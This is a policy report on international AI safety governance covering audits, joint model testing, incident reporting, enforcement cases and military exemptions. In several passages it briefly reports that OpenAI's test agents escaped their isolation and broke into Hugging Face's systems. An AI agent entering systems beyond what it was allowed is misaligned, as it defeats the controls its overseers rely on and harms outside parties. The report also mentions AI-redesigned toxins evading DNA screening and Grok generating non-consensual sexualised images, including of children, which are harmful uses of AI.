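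Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's design. To stop someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus, several of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They have about 80% of the market, according to the usual estimate, which comes from the industry. A buyer who wants to avoid screening can go to the other companies, which save money by not having a biologist examine doubtful orders.

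Companies that screen DNA orders can still miss dangerous ones. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They used simple tricks, such as splitting up the sequence and attaching harmless DNA, and 36 of the suppliers sent the fragments. Selling the fragments was legal, but a skilled person could have used them to reconstruct the virus.

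National rules still leave much of this to the companies. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. British guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

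Private cooperation has fixed technical problems much faster than any legislature could have. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that the software used to screen DNA orders failed to recognise them. They told the software's makers privately, and after an update the tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work as toxins, as Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025. But an update protects only against orders placed with companies that screen.

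### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits.

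The accord itself set no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with a White House task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Layer | What it should do | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
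| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The first layer includes ensuring that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, so it covers the failure behind the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who examined how OpenAI isolated its test agents might have found the weakness beforehand. But the companies have set no deadline for the audits and will write the minimum standards themselves.

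The accord also sets no penalty and names no public body to enforce it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

In 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored those companies, and others that joined later, on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about half the available points, and most companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights. Some may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security.

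Existing law could make the new promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its practices, which might include announcing an audit that never takes place. If Anthropic, for instance, wrote the accord's commitments into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 and then ignored them, the state could seek a penalty. The accord does not require any company to include the commitments in its framework.

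### The bill that failed the same day

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets a single senator block a bill by objecting. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

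Warner and Senator Brian Schatz had introduced the bill five days earlier. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It would reportedly also require developers to report incidents and to give the government 45 days of access to a new frontier model before release. The accord has no equivalent of either requirement.

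The penalties are still low for a large developer. Even if the board was certain to catch it, the imaginary company that saved €60 million by skipping safety work would have to break one rule for 240 days before the fines matched its savings. With a 30% chance of being caught, it would take 800 days for the expected fines to match them. The board's access to models before release would probably matter more than its fines, because the board could find a problem before the public was exposed to it.

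Warner had proposed a different bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But the NSA could only offer guidance, and King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the developer would not need the government's approval or have to fix what the testers found.

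Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the accord that those talks had stalled. Warner promised to keep pushing, but his bill, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire in January unless it passes.

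### Who should choose the auditor?

Private oversight has advantages. Many of the people able to test a frontier model work for developers or for small private groups such as METR, and few governments can match their pay or hire as quickly. The accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors, while European committees have already spent more than three years on their standards. A private auditor can also examine a company's offices in California, London and Singapore without a treaty, if the company agrees. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

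The main objection to private auditing is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. Even an auditor that charges nothing depends on the company for access to its models and staff.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a large German assessor, certified its quality system. The assessor announced its visits, so employees had time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the company's implants. EU law now requires assessors to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices. An AI auditor could similarly ask for a developer's logs from a day the auditor chooses.

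Good experimental evidence supports changing who hires the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, covering 473 industrial plants. About half the plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

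Auditors hired by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was well above it. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and their plants then polluted less. The trial tested the changes mostly together, so it can't establish how much each one mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model.

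In financial auditing, some conflict of interest remains even with a strong regulator. Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the energy company. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such work and created a public board to inspect auditors. In 2024 the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

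The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on frontier models, uses part of this approach. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, according to Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying*. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These reports might reveal a problem, but they wouldn't stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor.

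In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose and pay one of these regulators, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that did badly. Competition might improve testing methods, but it could also make regulators lenient, as it has among ship registries. Catastrophic failures are rare, so a government might take years to find out which regulators were careless.

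Random assignment would be safer but harder to start, because a lottery among two or three qualified auditors wouldn't achieve much. A government could instead collect a fee from each developer, appoint the auditor itself and receive the full report when the developer does. Several governments could share one list of approved auditors, which would give small countries access to experts they couldn't afford to employ. The governments would need to agree on who could remove an auditor from the list, and on which of them would act if an audit found a model dangerous.

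## Sharing tests, incident reports and investigations between agencies

Agencies can use their existing powers to agree on how to test models, warn each other about incidents and investigate companies together. This is quicker to arrange than a treaty because no agency needs new powers. How well it works depends largely on what the agencies are allowed to tell each other. An auditor hired by one government, for example, may find a dangerous fault in a model that people use in 40 countries, but be allowed to tell only that government and the developer.

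### Permission to share

Agencies need almost no legal permission to share test methods. Two institutes can put the same public questions to a model that anyone can download, and compare the scores without using a company's confidential information. Incident alerts are harder to share, because a regulator often learns the details from the company, and many countries forbid officials to pass on such information without legal authority. Joint investigations need the most permission, because each agency must be able to give the other internal documents and interview notes, and to use what it receives in its own case.

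Laws that allow this sharing tend to be narrow. Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, give confidential information to foreign regulators on a government list. The 2024 list included the European Commission and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, but no regulator in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The broader US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission share confidential files with a foreign agency, and collect evidence for it, if the agency promises confidentiality and similar help in return. The Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

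The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with those regulators. California's SB 53 lets state officials forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. If a developer reported a dangerous failure to California, the state might have to ask the federal government to warn the EU. Agencies often sign a memorandum of understanding to settle whom to call and how to protect files, but a memorandum can't override a secrecy law.

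### The network of AI safety institutes

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement describes planned work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, and qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

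The members changed the network's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and concentrates on how to measure what AI can do. The UK is coordinating it in 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists points on which members agree, such as reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable, but they had not settled how much evaluators should disclose about their methods. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help people build weapons, attack computers or get around a model's safeguards.

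The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on choosing an existing test, getting a model to perform at its best and finding errors in the code. It would help a new evaluator avoid problems such as a test so easy that all the leading models get nearly the same score. The network had promised shared approaches to interpreting tests in its mission statement, but the guide leaves interpretation out. A regulator could follow it and still not know whether a score was bad enough to delay a release. The guide also leaves out tests of AI agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

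### Three rounds of joint testing

The network has published three joint exercises, the last of which had two parts.

| Published | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages | Singapore, UK, United States |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with some separate runs by Australia and Japan |
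| July 2025, first part | Two unnamed models | Whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, in nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, second part | Two unnamed open models | Agents' hacking skills | UK, Australia, EU AI Office |

In the first joint testing exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same maths problems and scored it at 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to differences in how each institute's code read the answers and how much space it gave the model to reason. After the institutes compared code, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. On a reading test, giving the model different instructions changed its score by more than nine points.

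Differences this large would matter in enforcement. Suppose a law restricted any model scoring above 95% on a test of dangerous knowledge. Given the scores from the maths test, Singapore would have cleared the model at first and restricted it after fixing its code, while Britain would still have cleared it. A company could fairly ask a court why its product was legal in London but not in Singapore, so countries that want a common threshold first need to agree on how to run the test.

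For the second exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though usually within 10–15% of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The researchers ran most of the tests only once, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

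UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that AI agents passed about 40% of the English tasks on fraud and leaks, and that neither of the two models tested passed more than about 57% in any language. The best scores in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99%, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different. The institutes also used AI models to grade the agents. These graders disagreed with human reviewers on 23–28% of cases, usually because they were more lenient. An agency that relies on AI graders because it has too few staff to read the transcripts might therefore approve unsafe agents.

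The work was unevenly divided. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of every member and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern. Either country may have preferred its role. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan regulator that wanted to act on the results would therefore have to rely on a test that another country ran, with a grader that often misjudged answers in Kiswahili, one of Kenya's main languages.

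The network cannot force developers to hand over models or members to take part, and it cannot stop the release of a model that fails testing. The United States did not join the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. Members can test models before release if companies let them, as the British and American institutes did together in late 2024 with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model, but only to enforce EU law.

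The American institute has become a less dependable partner. It has changed its name twice since the launch, most recently from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The other members can still publish their own tests, but most of the leading developers are American, and CAISSI is the member best placed to test their models early.

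### Warning the neighbours

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told the public nothing for more than two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, a member must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected, and share details such as the time, place and likely cause.

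The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and each government decides whether its own accident is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that comes from nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses fuel. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no country has admitted to the release. The amounts in the rest of Europe were harmless, so the responsible government might argue that it had no duty to report.

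The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, leave less to a government's judgement. Officials have 48 hours to assess a possible emergency using four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

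If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government has to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO can also act on news and other unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, about a day late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the new coronavirus's genome by then, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist's team published one without official permission. The WHO could not penalise China for the delay.

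Countries also have a good reason to report late. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists had identified it. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. The health regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions, but the WHO can't stop a government from imposing them. A government that watched this happen might well wait for more data before it reports.

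An AI agreement could adapt the four questions so that officials ask whether the harm was serious, whether the model's behaviour was unexpected, whether it reached systems in another country and whether other developers' models could do the same. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met at least two of these criteria. The body receiving alerts would also need a right like the WHO's to act on outside reports, because an AI company or its government may prefer not to report an incident.

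Those who report incidents promptly should also face milder consequences than those who stay silent. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. AI regulators could similarly reduce fines for developers that report early, though a full exemption would let a careless company avoid punishment just by filing a report. Governments could also promise not to restrict a reported model until their experts have exchanged evidence, except in an emergency.

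### The Paris Declaration

President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced a declaration on testing, accountability and incident reports. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

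Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts only six countries but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Neither list includes xAI.

The declaration is not a treaty, and its wording is firmer on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What leaves room for inaction |
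|---|---|---|
| Testing | To set up a common framework and publish findings in a standard format | There is no deadline, and they need publish only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control", with no inspection |
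| Liability | Governments should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | They only "recognize the need" to do so |
| Incidents | Better sharing of timely information about serious incidents | They "recognize the value" of this, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Covers "systemic risks", a term the declaration does not define |

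The shutdown promise is probably the most useful, because it covers internal use, where the Hugging Face breach began. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed it. The incident section is the weakest, because it begins with a general commitment to information sharing and early warning but doesn't specify which office should receive an alert or how soon it must be sent. Governments agreed on a binding duty to notify five months after Chernobyl, whereas four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the Paris signatories had agreed only to consider whether they needed a mechanism.

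All the signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little for a company whose national authority has set none. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk. But it does give NAAIMES a possible role in making test results easier to compare, and governments could start publishing their findings in one format without waiting for the countries that stayed out.

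### Eight answers to Grok

In December 2025, users found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would "undress" people in photographs. It was soon making thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them of children, without the subjects' consent, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Many users made and shared the images on X, xAI's social network.

Authorities in at least eight jurisdictions responded separately. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. India demanded reports on compliance, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. French investigators raided X's Paris offices. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

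In Britain, Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) reported that, by 15 January, X said it had added restrictions to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that a second British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees privacy, began its own investigation.

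X changed Grok within weeks, while it faced demands from several governments at once, so Just Security's conclusion that nobody effectively stopped Grok seems slightly too harsh. But X blocked the images only where they were illegal, which left people elsewhere with less protection. The authorities also had to collect much of the same evidence separately. Ofcom refused to release X's first reply to it when a member of the public asked. An investigator in Brazil or California would have needed legal permission to see that reply, or would have had to ask X the same questions again.

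No regulator appears to have collected a fine over the images by early December. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, judging by the title of its *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so it has good reason to make sure its case would survive an appeal.

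Just Security proposes a network of AI safety institutes, including China's, that would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI system causes harm across borders. Governments would also sign agreements requiring their regulators to respond to each other's warnings as far as national law allowed. That requirement could have helped with Grok, but faster alerts would have helped less, because the images were already public and the authorities acting on them were communications regulators, privacy offices and prosecutors. Most safety institutes have no power over a social network, so an alert system for AI would need to reach whichever agency can act.

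### One investigation of Clearview, two decisions

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and let police search them by face. In July 2020 the British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation. The regulators already had a memorandum of understanding, and both belonged to an international privacy enforcement arrangement that sets rules for sharing confidential information. They gathered evidence together, but each reached its own decision under its own country's law.

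In November 2021 Australia's privacy regulator published its finding that Clearview had broken privacy law, and ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. The regulator could not impose a fine directly. Clearview appealed but withdrew its appeal in 2023, so the order stands. In 2024 the regulator decided not to pursue the company further, although it had not publicly confirmed that Clearview had deleted the images.

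Britain fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022, less than half the £17 million it had first proposed. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies, which the tribunal considered beyond the reach of British data protection law. When a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back in October 2025, Britain had still not collected any of the fine.

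Even working jointly, Australia took 16 months to reach a decision and Britain took 22, while X restricted Grok within weeks. The cases differed because X had a large business in the countries threatening it, and Clearview had almost nothing to lose in Britain or Australia. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview more than €90 million in total. It appears to have paid none of these fines, and American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines.

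Ofcom has the same difficulty with smaller websites. Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety group, told a parliamentary committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that collecting fines from foreign sites with no British assets is "particularly challenging". If such a site blocks British users, Ofcom can't ask a court to cut off the site's income just because it hasn't paid. Griffiths suggests changing the law so that an unpaid fine would be enough. That would help only against sites that want British customers.

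People in Illinois got further by suing Clearview under a state law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. The company could not ignore an American court as easily as a British fine. In 2022 it settled one lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the people in Clearview's photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then worth about $50 million.

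A foreign regulator investigating an American AI developer would benefit from involving an American agency from the start. The Federal Trade Commission can already collect evidence for a foreign partner, but it may decline a request that conflicts with the administration's policy. A state attorney general may be more willing to help. Before they begin, the agencies should agree on what they can share and which of them will seek an order that the company can't ignore without serious consequences.

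## Exemptions, vetoes and withdrawals by states

Governments negotiate the rules for enforcing safety standards, and most want to keep some of their own secrets, weapons or industries outside those rules. For example, an American agency and a foreign regulator usually can't investigate what the American military does with a company's AI models, even if they work together. Some governments write an exemption into the agreement. Others withhold their consent until the talks fail, or join and later stop cooperating.

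### Nuclear plants outside the safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. In the 1960s West Germany, Italy and Japan complained that inspections would take up their nuclear companies' time and expose their trade secrets, while American competitors would face no inspections. President Johnson answered in December 1967 by offering to open American plants to IAEA inspectors, except those with "direct national security significance". The other four recognised nuclear powers later made offers of their own, and each can still withhold from inspection whatever it considers military.

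The IAEA inspects few of the plants that the nuclear powers offer to open to it, because its budget is small and a country that already has bombs gains little by diverting material from a civilian reactor. The United States has listed more than 200 plants, but the agency inspects only a handful. Exempting the nuclear powers from mandatory inspections harms fairness more than security. Brazil, for example, has refused the Additional Protocol partly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

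Countries without nuclear weapons also have an exemption, apparently unused so far, that lets them take uranium out of normal safeguards while it fuels a submarine. Australia plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and has been negotiating with the IAEA over how inspectors could confirm that the fuel is still there without studying the reactor.

A similar exemption for military AI would leave a much larger gap, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and both countries would probably claim it. If a country had a million AI chips and could withhold 5% of them as military, it could keep 50,000 chips from inspectors, enough for several training runs of the size they would be looking for.

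### Military AI in two European agreements

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the international law of war is better suited to regulating lethal force. The Act does cover systems that are also used for other purposes, so it applies to a police force that starts using image-recognition software built for an army.

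It is less clear who decides what counts as national security. A government could claim that its border surveillance software is for national security, and the national AI authority would have no obvious right to check. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim, ruling that EU privacy law still applied to phone companies when governments ordered them to keep customers' data for national security. But the AI Act excludes national security activities no matter who carries them out, so the court's reasoning may not apply there.

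The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence. Countries that join also need not apply it to national security, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer seeking to apply the treaty would have to argue that the test had interfered with somebody's rights, such as privacy.

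The convention covers public authorities and the companies that act for them. For all other companies, each government declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". This choice let both the United States, which had wanted a treaty about public bodies, and the EU, which wanted companies included, sign. It resembles Gilligan's idea that members can accept different levels of commitment, but the lower level is so vague that a government could meet it by doing very little. Members report to one another at a conference that cannot fine anybody.

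### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

Few American laws address what the armed forces may do with a language model, so Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024. The company let the Pentagon use them for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

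On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. He also said he might instead declare Claude essential to national security and compel the company to supply it without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

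The government mainly argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. Government lawyers added that Anthropic's increasingly hostile public criticism meant the Pentagon could no longer trust the company to protect the integrity of its models.

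Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. The company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon may also punish a company for refusing its terms.

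Two courts have ruled differently, under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond and had no evidence that it would sabotage a model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the majority considered it part of the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology.

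So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the purchases that the second law covers, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic was unlawful. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

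Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, the company could hardly have enforced them. The California court noted that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses Claude. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but a defence secretary can change it without Congress's approval. A statute would last longer, and Congress could order the Pentagon's inspector general to check compliance.

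### Can inspectors visit a secret site?

States have let inspectors into highly secret sites by agreeing in advance what could stay hidden. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' shapes. This protected the secrets well enough, and inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. When relations broke down after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia refused to resume inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

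Britain's civilian nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses even the country's main nuclear weapons factories. It checks that they are safe for workers and neighbours but leaves warhead design to the Ministry of Defence. In 2018 it prosecuted the company running the factories over an electrical near miss, and a court fined the company £1 million.

A civilian inspector with security clearance could do the same at a military AI laboratory. The inspector could check how the laboratory isolates its agents during tests, which is where OpenAI failed, without learning what the agents are for. But the inspection would not show whether the military was using AI lawfully. Other countries would also have to trust the inspector's findings, unless they negotiated visits of their own.

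### How one government stopped the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to send anyone to check.

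Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and vaccine plants, and a new organisation would have visited a random selection of them. It could also have investigated suspicious outbreaks and, if enough members agreed, suspected weapons sites.

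In July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft, even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so the US refusal ended the talks. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

The United States objected that inspections could miss cheating and expose secrets. A vaccine factory can make weapons with much of the same equipment, and its staff can clean that equipment before inspectors arrive. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within weeks, so inspectors cannot track quantities of microbes as the IAEA tracks plutonium. A government could also cheat by using an undeclared building. Inspections would expose honest countries' defences against biological attack and their companies' trade secrets. The United States had the most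 to lose because it had the largest biotechnology industry.

Supporters replied that inspectors did not need to catch every cheat. If visits made declared factories too risky to use, a government would have to build secret ones, which cost more and which spies or defectors might reveal. UN inspectors had found evidence in Iraq in 1995, when they discovered that the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had helped weaken the visits they later called ineffective.

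The objection about effectiveness was probably the stronger one, since the inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the draft offered. The objection about trade secrets was weaker because chemical inspectors had already been visiting private factories for four years under rules that let companies cover equipment. But trade secrets are harder to protect in biology, because a swab might pick up a company's most valuable microbe and whoever had the swab could grow more of it. AI companies would have the same worry about model weights.

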